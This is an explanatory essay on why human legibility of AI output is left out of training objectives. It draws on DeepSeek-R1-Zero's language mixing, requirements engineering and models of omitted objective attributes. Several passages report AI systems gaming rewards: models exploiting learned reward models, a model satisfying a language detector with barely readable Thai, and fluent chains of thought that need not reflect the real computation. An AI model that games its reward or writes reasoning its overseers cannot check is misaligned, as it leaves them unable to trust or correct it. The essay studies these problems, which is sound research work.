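# Why human legibility is left out of AI objectives, and how to elicit it

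## What legibility means and how it can be missing from an objective

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow an AI system's output and spot errors in it in a given time. People who commission or use these systems usually expect legibility without thinking much about it. For example, a lawyer expects to be able to read a contract that a model drafted, and a programmer expects to be able to read code that it wrote. However, developers train a model towards an objective, which is a quantity that training raises or lowers, and in many cases that quantity does not depend on whether anyone can read the result. Researchers and engineers disagree about why legibility is missing from objectives, and some think it should stay out.

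### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, with a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A revised account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature that September. The two papers describe the objective, the defect that followed and the repairs. Other developers took up the method, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that the model had been "quite influential" among AI researchers.

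Before answering, both models write a long working text called the chain of thought. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to produce it by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, had two equally weighted parts. An accuracy reward compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that this reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of markers. Guo and colleagues explain that the markers were there to help "interpretability" and later analysis, but the check covered only the markers, so any text between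 them would pass.

A reward that an automatic check computes in this way is a verifiable reward. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes such rewards as pass/fail checks that replace a learned reward model, a second model that scores the text. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, a model under training finds and exploits their flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, says the main attractions of rewarding only the final answer are low cost and high reliability. DeepSeek also hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, and to test this it deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself.

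A little arithmetic shows how such a reward can change the language of a text that it never measures. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm gave each attempt an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16. Suppose that four attempts are correct and twelve wrong, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes everything in the four correct attempts more likely, including any switch from Chinese to English along the way. If attempts that mix languages are right slightly more often, mixing grows. Li and colleagues observed this pattern in successive versions of another model, Tina-Open-RS1: mixing increased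 as training went on, and within each group the mixed attempts did better than the monolingual ones. The main thing holding R1-Zero to its earlier way of writing was a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. It was a weak one. The team gave it a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps.

The training worked, as measured by the reward. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January report, and to 77.9% according to the Nature article. But R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and its responses could lack the formatting that helps a user find the answer. In the supplement to the Nature article, the team suggests that the mixing occurred because it had first trained the underlying model mostly on Chinese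 and English text. The severity of the mixing is open to argument, because Li and colleagues, who sampled the models differently, counted less of it in R1-Zero than in its repaired successor.

That successor was DeepSeek-R1. The first repair was to give the model a few thousand readable examples, called cold-start data, to imitate before any reinforcement learning. The company describes its motive for this as "primarily product-driven". To make the examples, the team sampled reasoning from R1-Zero and kept the attempts with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. The company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, translated reasoning that mixed languages into the language of the question. It also summarized the steps, because R1-Zero's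 own summary gave only the final answer.

The second repair went into the reward itself. During reinforcement learning the team added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The count covered the chain of thought, so a chain of 1,000 words with 900 in the target language earned 0.9. The team added this score to the other rewards. Accuracy was worth 0 or 1 and language at most 1, so a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language could at best tie with a right answer reasoned entirely in the wrong one. The language score mattered most on easy questions, where all 16 attempts were right and only language separated them.

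The team then collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the improved model for another round of imitation, and threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In a last round of reinforcement learning, they added reward models of human preference for general questions.

To test how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and held steady with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. The company accepted this loss because the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes the text more readable. One small model and two benchmarks are a narrow basis for generalizing, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. When Li and colleagues forced another reasoning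 model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to answer Chinese prompts only in Chinese, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction helped on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

Guo and colleagues also report scores, in per cent, for each stage between R1-Zero and R1:

| Model | What the team had added | AIME 2024 (maths) | CNMO 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) |
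|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Accuracy and format rewards only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Readable cold-start examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of filtered reasoning and general samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with preference rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

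Mathematics scores dropped sharply after training on the readable examples, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the cold-start set. Later stages made up the loss on AIME, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad problems and the science questions. Because each stage changed several things at once, these results don't show whether readability caused those gaps or the gains in coding and general answers.

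### Legible to whom, and for what

A chain of thought in flawless English can skip the step that contains the mistake and still get the maximum language-consistency reward. Whether a text is legible also depends on who reads it, why they are reading it and how much time they have. For example, DeepSeek tuned R1 for Chinese and English, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may reason and reply in English when the user writes in another language. A user who reads only Thai could not understand that text, however fluent the English.

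Readers differ in their purposes. A student may want to learn a method, an auditor to find an error, and a safety team to see whether a model is planning something harmful. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, addresses something like the auditor's purpose. It defines legibility as the property of reasoning that is "clear and easy to check", and measures it by how accurately people under a time limit could judge whether a solution was correct. The paper calls this only one of many ways to measure legibility. The time limit matters because an expert with unlimited hours can check almost anything. The paper also defines checkability, the measurable part of legibility, which holds when a verifier accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones.

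Other researchers use the word differently, and Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) object to the inconsistency in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Some researchers have assessed whether a person could follow the reasoning, using an AI judge in place of the person, while others have had an AI judge look for meaningless passages. Roytburg and colleagues show a weaker language model part of a stronger model's reasoning and test whether the weaker model can then reach the right answer. The choice of measure changes the ranking considerably. Among their twelve models, Gemma-3-12B came first for brevity and seventh for usefulness to weaker models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came tenth for brevity and first for usefulness. A claim that one model is more legible than another therefore means little unless the reader and the task are specified.

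Explainability differs from legibility in that it means giving an account of how a system reached its output. A completed sudoku is legible because anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes, but it doesn't show how the solver filled it in. A full record of the computations inside a neural network would account for its output but help almost nobody check it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction and say that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

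Reasoning can also be legible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what actually led to the answer. For DeepSeek's cold-start data, annotators and a second model rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a first-person, conversational style. R1 learned to write that way, using "I" where R1-Zero had tended to use "we" or no pronoun. This made the text more pleasant to follow but gave no assurance that it tracked the computation behind the answer any better, and DeepSeek warned that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". Monitoring a model through its chain of thought requires both legibility and faithfulness, as Jose argues in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025).

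Jose's results also show why it is necessary to specify whether legibility refers to the reasoning or the final response. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote reasoning full of nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then gave a coherent final response. Developers often set different requirements for the two texts. In R1's last training stage, the helpfulness score depended only on the final summary, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes automatic checks that apply only to the text after the marker that closes the reasoning. One check penalises an Arabic answer for containing Latin letters, with a penalty that grows with their share of the text, but the reasoning can be in any script without losing reward.

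### Three kinds of omission

Legibility can be missing from an objective because nobody stated it as a requirement. A tax authority that commissions a model to draft assessments may never mention that an inspector has to be able to follow them, because this seems too obvious to say. The remedy is elicitation, which means finding out what people require, including what they do not say unprompted.

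The inspector may also have said so, but nobody wrote it into the specification, meaning the document, annotation guide or test plan the engineers work from. More interviews would do little good in that case. Somebody has to check that each need stated in a meeting has a matching line in the specification.

A specification can also contain the requirement without the training rewarding it. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a small-scale example. In one test, the prompt specified which language to answer in but let the models reason in any language. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of the eight languages. DeepSeek had trained the released version of that model only to imitate R1's samples, which were mainly in Chinese and English, so no reward had ever depended on following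 such an instruction.

R1-Zero comes closest to this last kind. The team wanted the reasoning marked off so that people could interpret and analyse it, and to that end rewarded only the use of the marks. The fit is imperfect because the team deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained, and because its account, written afterwards, is a poor guide to what it expected beforehand. The team went much further with R1, making clear and coherent reasoning a design aim, setting a readable pattern for the examples and filtering out what did not fit. Most of R1's readability came from these examples and filters, since only the choice of language had its own reward term.

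Even a term in the reward may measure less than its name suggests. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that scores language consistency as a yes-or-no result from an off-the-shelf language detector. When the experimenters combined this reward with a second one, from a stronger model that judged the reasoning, the trained model often produced supposedly Thai reasoning full of Chinese and English words. It had apparently learned to include just enough of the target language to pass the detector's check. The language reward was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people wanted, and training raised the score while the text remained hard to read. DeepSeek's word count is also a proxy, though it is more fine-grained than a yes-or-no result.

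### Five views of the omission

There are five competing views on why legibility is missing from AI objectives and whether it should be. The DeepSeek accounts contain some evidence for each view, so this case alone cannot show which is right.

- Nobody states the requirement because everybody assumes it: on this view DeepSeek's engineers took readable reasoning for granted, and it became an explicit aim only after R1-Zero had failed to provide it.
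- Only what can be scored gets in: a program can match an answer, run a test or count the words in one language, so those things entered DeepSeek's rewards, and clarity, which no simple program can measure, did not.
- Legibility costs too much and the wrong people pay: the developer bears the lost coding points and the annotators' wages while the benefit goes to readers, so DeepSeek took on the expense only when it wanted a product that users would like.
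- Legibility should stay out of the reward: R1-Zero was right to leave the reasoning alone, because pressure to write in a human style may close off better methods or teach a model to produce reasoning that merely looks good, and a separate summary can serve the reader.
- Machine checking can replace human reading: if a program can confirm the answer, nobody has to follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's mixed languages did no harm in the mathematics and coding for which DeepSeek had built the checks, a position close to Guo and colleagues' hope for any task that a verifier can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans".

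## The view that nobody states it because everybody assumes it

Requirements engineers, who find out what customers need from a system before anyone builds it, have long dealt with needs that customers never mention. In their explanation, a customer who has only ever commissioned work from people expects to be able to read the result and sees no reason to mention it, so the engineers don't record legibility as a requirement.

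### Knowledge that customers keep to themselves

Discussions of the problem often begin with Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". PMI's *Uncovering tacit knowledge in projects*, a presentation for project managers, uses this remark to distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into formal language, from tacit knowledge, which rests on individual experience. Polanyi's example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. Similarly, an experienced code reviewer may see that mistakes will be hard to find in a badly written program, yet struggle to list the features that hide them.

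Words may still convey some of this knowledge. *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge with a Grammar-Targeted Interview Method* (Zappavigna, 2007) argues that Polanyi's remark rests on a weak model of language, because speakers convey what they know through grammatical patterns they use without noticing. If so, the reviewer's standards may show in how she complains about bad code, even if she could not write them out as rules.

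In 2011 Pete Sawyer, Vincenzo Gervasi and Bashar Nuseibeh named this problem the "unknown known", meaning knowledge that a customer holds but withholds from the requirements analyst. The term adds the combination missing from the list Donald Rumsfeld gave when he was US defence secretary: known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. They described four ways in which this happens, and each is easy to imagine with legibility. A tax inspector may keep quiet for his own advantage, if he suspects that managers will use a description of his checks to replace him. He may not see that the information has any value, because he takes it for granted that a draft has to be readable. He may try to explain what he needs and fail, like the code reviewer. Or he may not know that he has the knowledge, if he has always caught errors by spotting a figure in an unusual place and has never noticed how much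 he relies on the layout. A direct question is likely to work only in the second case, where he hadn't thought the information worth mentioning.

Gervasi, Sawyer, Nuseibeh and others developed the idea into a framework in 2013. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, explain it and apply it to conversations between customers and analysts. It describes a piece of information by four properties: whether it is relevant to the system, whether a person has access to it (can use it in reasoning or acting), whether the person can express it, and whether the person has articulated it, meaning actually said it. Combinations of these properties give four classes, shown here with hypothetical examples from the tax authority:

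| Class | Who has the information | Legibility example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer has said it and the analyst has understood it | Every figure must come with the rule behind it |
| Known unknown | The customer has not said it, but the analyst suspects that the customer knows it | The analyst guesses that inspectors have a checking routine and asks about it |
| Unknown known | The customer knows it and the analyst has no idea that it exists | Inspectors compare each draft with last year's, so the order of the lines matters |
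| Unknown unknown | Neither of them has it | Nobody has considered that a draft might change language halfway through |

Ferrari and colleagues staged 34 interviews in which domain experts and software engineers played customers with an idea for a new system. An art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that the photo libraries he depended on held many of the pictures only on paper, but he did not think this was relevant until the analyst asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff. In another interview, about a smart lift, neither side thought of safety certification, so no question to the customer could have revealed it.

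They also write out a harder case, in which the customer cannot fully express what he knows:

$$\text{tacit}(k^*) = \text{relevant}(k^*) \wedge \text{accessible}_c(k^*) \wedge \neg\,\text{expressible}_c(k^*) \wedge \text{articulated}_c(k) \wedge \neg\,\text{accessible}_a(k^*)$$

Here $c$ is the customer and $a$ the analyst. The customer has something relevant in mind, $k^*$, but cannot express it properly. He says something related, $k$, from which the analyst cannot infer $k^*$. A legibility requirement could easily take this form. A manager asks for "clear" assessments, meaning that an inspector should be able to find a wrong figure within ten minutes, and the engineer thinks he wants short sentences and headings. Since both agree that the assessments should be clear, neither notices the misunderstanding. Ferrari and colleagues found that ambiguity usually helps an analyst, because he asks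 about remarks that puzzle him, but he has no reason to ask about a remark he has misread without noticing.

Of the ambiguous remarks made by customers who were software engineers, 59% led to a requirement that the customer had wrongly assumed was understood. The figure was 15% for domain experts, who had mostly left out facts about their field. This fits the idea that people leave most unsaid when they think the listener shares their background. But the evidence is weak, because the two groups proposed different kinds of product, and the researchers conducted the interviews and classified the remarks themselves. They also advise readers not to generalize from the numbers.

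### Why people leave the obvious unsaid

Leaving things out is normally efficient. The British philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more, a rule known as the maxim of quantity. Listeners count on this, so they look for a reason behind any detail that seems unnecessary. If a client told a law firm to write a whole contract in the same language, the lawyers would wonder whether an earlier contract had mixed languages.

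How much a speaker can leave out depends on what the speaker and listener have in common. *Requirements Elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) includes in this common ground what the engineer and the stakeholder know about each other, and the expectations, conventions and culture around them. A client can safely leave readability out of a request to a human contractor, because both have spent their lives reading documents that people wrote for people. Leaving it out is riskier when the writer is an AI system trained on a score.

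Stating everything has a drawback, even when the listener is a machine. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on prompts with 1 to 19 requirements. Performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

The British software engineer Michael Jackson worked out where unstated assumptions belong in the design of a system. For Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, a requirement $R$ is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. A specification $S$ describes what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world. An environment assertion $E$ is a fact about the world that holds whatever the machine does. The design is sound if

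$$E, S \vdash R,$$

which means that the requirement follows from the environment assertions and the specification without any further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read sensors. Jackson supposes that the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor.

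For the tax authority, the requirement might be that no wrong assessment reaches a taxpayer, and the specification might be that the model produces a draft for every case. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if inspectors catch the errors in the drafts. They mostly did when human clerks wrote the drafts, and nobody needed to write this assumption down. But if a model drafts in an unfamiliar way, inspectors may miss its errors even though it meets its specification. Jackson warned about such failures. He held that an environment assertion must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and he called human habits and skills notoriously hard to predict.

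Jackson's paper also gives an idea of how a careful team can overlook legibility. He lists "The operator interface must be easy to learn" among the things people call requirements, but says his account probably does not extend to it because he is concerned with a system's functions. Legibility is a similar demand, so a team could apply his method well and still treat it only as a fact about the inspectors, not as something the machine must bring about.

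### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar gap in contracts between people. No employment contract lists everything an employee must do and avoid. The parties cannot foresee every situation, and writing down even those they can foresee would cost too much. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argued that a reward function is incomplete in the same way.

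*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would align the agent's behaviour with the principal's aims in every possible state of the world. For a language model, this would require a reward $r(x, y)$ that is correct for every possible input $x$ and output $y$. Nobody can write such a function because real uses are too varied to list in advance.

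Contracts between people work despite their gaps because courts read implied terms into them and custom tells both sides what counts as acceptable work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms would walk round the vase, although nobody had mentioned vases, because he knows his employer would object to breaking it. The robot gets the same reward whether or not the vase breaks, so it takes the shortest route.

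Readability, like the vase, goes unstated because people assume it. A junior lawyer whose contract does not mention readable drafts will produce them anyway, because she knows what a draft is for and expects her supervisor to send back a bad one. If a reward function leaves readability out, training treats a readable answer and an unreadable one with the same score as equally good, so the omission can remove the requirement altogether. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build AI that fills gaps as people do, by connecting an incomplete instruction with the norms around it.

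### What language models have learned from text

The robot in the example has no information about vases or employers. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before any reward applies to it, and it picks up many unwritten rules from that writing. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 555 combinations of a behaviour and a setting, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. American participants rated how appropriate each was on a scale from 0 to 9, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating. Its estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Three later models each did better than at least 96% of the participants.

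The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to predict the group's average while the participants gave their own opinions. The models also made some odd errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while the human average was 6.43. Even so, ignorance of ordinary norms is no longer a good explanation for a model's failure to follow them. But a model that knows a norm may still not act on it, and none of the 555 situations involved writing something for another person to check.

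The experiments by Yang and colleagues come closer to that. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases the models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers counted as guessing it. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. On format, for example, models often opened with a high-level summary without being told to. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more, so current models would probably do better.

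On these figures, models already supply much of what makes a page look readable. But they were worst at guessing conditional requirements, and what a particular reader needs to catch an error is often conditional, such as a note wherever a calculation departs from the usual method. Their guesses were also unstable. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" if the prompt did not ask for them. A customer who relied on skimmable outputs would have got them less often without changing the prompt. Yang and colleagues suspect that models are good at format because developers instil widely shared preferences like these in the later stages of training. If they are right, some of the requirements that models seem to infer are ones developers had already trained them to meet.

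Local conventions are harder still. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group of models that answered difficult exam questions together. The group had a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." A record of previous rounds was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule, even when the newcomer was a frontier model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped, but results varied widely with the type of rule and the model. When members of the group also had meaningless habits, the newcomer tended to copy those along with the rule, even when the experimenters penalized it for doing so.

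The experiment used arbitrary rules so that they could not have appeared in any model's training text. Legibility has a purpose that a model can reason about, which should make it easier to infer. But the details of what an office finds easy to check are often just as local, and people enforce them just as silently. An inspector who finds a model's drafts hard to follow may stop using them. A model that copies the office's old drafts indiscriminately could reproduce their stock phrases but miss the one feature inspectors use to find mistakes.

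Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell have since revised their position along these lines. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they and a co-author argue that values from earlier training are not enough, because norms keep changing and vary between groups. They want AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to detect a group's disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust.

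The original argument still mostly holds for what happens during training. DeepSeek's base model was trained on vast amounts of text in which each writer kept to one language, so it had ample opportunity to learn that convention. R1-Zero still began to mix languages when trained with a reward that did not include the convention. A model may start out following a norm it learned from text, but an objective that omits the norm does little to preserve it.

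### Developers do talk about readability

At least among AI developers, legibility does not go unstated. They write about it often, which they would rarely do if everybody took it for granted. DeepSeek made readable reasoning an aim for R1, and researchers at OpenAI have measured legibility with human judges. Developers who build products on top of these models mention it too. For example, a travel-adviser prompt that Yang and colleagues reproduce includes the instruction "Be clear and engaging".

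A defender of the view can reply that the person who needs legibility and the person who writes the reward are often strangers. In the tax authority's case, the inspector reads the drafts, a manager commissions the system, a software firm writes the prompt and an AI company trains the model. Everyone at the AI company may agree that readable output matters without knowing that this inspector has ten minutes per case and works from last year's form. In the 2013 framework's terms, legibility in general is a known known inside the company, but the inspector's version remains an unknown known. Jackson counted it as an advantage of a specification that programmers can work from it without considering the customer's requirement or the world outside the machine. That division of labour is efficient as long as somebody has put the requirement into the specification.

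Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that developers and users notice different things. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts even when the prompt left them out, so developers were often spelling out what they would have got anyway. But the travel prompt, despite its careful instructions about tone, did not tell the model to mention visas, which a traveller might badly need to know about.

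The reply implies that legibility should no longer be left out of the objective when the people who set the reward also read the output. R1-Zero is a counterexample. DeepSeek's engineers wanted to analyse its reasoning themselves, yet they chose not to constrain it. Interviewing them would not have changed that choice, because they already knew what they wanted to read.

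## The view that only what can be scored gets in

A second view attributes omissions like DeepSeek's to a measurement problem. People want legible output and say so, but nobody has an easy way to score it, so training leaves it out.

### What training needs from a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a firm trains a model to draft tax assessments on 1,000 practice cases, with 16 attempts at each. A program needs only seconds to compare the final figure in each of the 16,000 drafts with the correct one. An inspector who spent ten minutes judging how easy each draft was to check would need about 2,700 hours, and a colleague might well disagree with her scores.

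In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said this kind of practice requires the developer to be able to start a new attempt, run many attempts efficiently and reward them. Wei offers a similar rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Legibility does badly by these standards because testing it directly requires somebody to read the text.

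In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, Verma (2026) writes that a learned judge teaches a model taste, while a program such as a unit test teaches it judgment. Readability is mostly taste in this sense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise warns that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

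Software gives some idea of how much an automatic score can miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had 296 AI-written changes reviewed by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A common reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. METR's earlier study of 18 tasks (2025) also found working code that nobody could easily use as it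 stood.

Only part of this gap concerns legibility, because maintainers also rejected changes that failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

### Why anyone needs to read the output

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask why people want to understand a system's output at all. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it to a human in understandable terms, a definition that covers both legibility and explainability. They argue that people need interpretability when a problem is incompletely formalized. People care about something they have not managed to write into the objective or the tests, so they look at the system's reasoning to see whether they are getting it.

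They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. A tax authority that knows its model gets 3% of ordinary assessments wrong can plan for those errors. But if its test cases include no inherited businesses, the 3% doesn't measure how the model handles them, and somebody has to read its draft assessments of those businesses.

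Doshi-Velez and Kim give five situations in which this happens:

- In science, people want knowledge but cannot fully state in advance what would count as knowledge.
- In safety work, nobody can list every way in which a complex system might fail.
- In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode completely.
- An objective may be a proxy, as when a clinical system aims at lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
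- Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

They also say explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long study and use have given people good reason to trust the system. Their examples include sorting post by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft.

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that when stakeholders ask for interpretability, they presumably want something that common evaluation measures cannot capture. Most of these measures need only a model's predictions and the correct answers. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but can typically optimize only productivity directly.

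Lipton also describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. Learning this pattern improves a model's score when the score is based on predictions and outcomes, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the estimate would probably object.

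If this view is right, legibility is missing from objectives because it is hard to score, and people want it because other things they care about are hard to score too. A team that could score everything it cared about would have little need to read the output. Adding a score for legibility would therefore not complete the objective, although it would help people notice what else was missing.

The argument fits the auditor better than it fits some other readers. A client, for example, has to understand a contract before signing it, however well it scores, because it will bind her. The argument could be extended to her case by counting every desired quality that an objective omits, including her understanding, as incompleteness, but that would make it nearly circular.

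### A model of omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of what happens to an attribute that people value when an objective omits it. The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people value. The value of a state, $U(s)$, rises with every attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below $b_i$. The objective includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the system changes the state until the objective is as high as possible.

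Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Overall value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

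Theorem 1 describes where this process ends. If the state settles at some point $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

Every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the system has settled at a state where some omitted attribute, say legibility, is still above its minimum. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, lowering legibility slightly frees some resources, which the system can use to raise an attribute that the objective includes, say correctness. The new state is possible and scores higher on the objective, so the system had not reached the maximum.

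An example with two attributes shows what this can cost. Let $c$ be correctness and $r$ legibility, neither below zero. Readers value $c + r$, the resource limit is $c^2 + r^2 \le 100$, and the objective mentions only $c$. Training starts at (6, 8) and moves along the limit:

| Correctness | Legibility | Value to readers | Legibility lost per unit of correctness gained, at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
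| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1.00 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 | 1.33 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 9.90 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 7.02 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | No limit |

At first readers gain, because each added unit of correctness lowers legibility by less than one unit. Value peaks at about 14.14, where correctness and legibility are equal, and is back at its starting level when correctness reaches 8 and legibility falls to 6. The last tenth of a unit of correctness lowers legibility by 1.41 units. If a developer asked for their opinion early in training, readers would say the model was improving.

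Theorem 1 does not by itself show that the omission does harm. If readers valued correctness twice as much as legibility and the limit were $c + r \le 10$, then (10, 0) would be the best possible state. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which value falls as low as one likes:

1. For every level of value $u$, the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and are worth at least $u$ form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
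2. The lowest possible level of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

In the example, the floor at zero limits the loss to four units. The quadratic limit cannot show the effect of a lower floor, because $r^2$ grows again once $r$ falls below zero, but the limit $2^c + 2^r \le 20$ can. Under this limit, optimizing $c$ alone leads to a value of about 4.25 with a floor of zero and about −5.7 with a floor of −10. Negative legibility might stand for a text so persuasive that readers accept more errors than they would without it.

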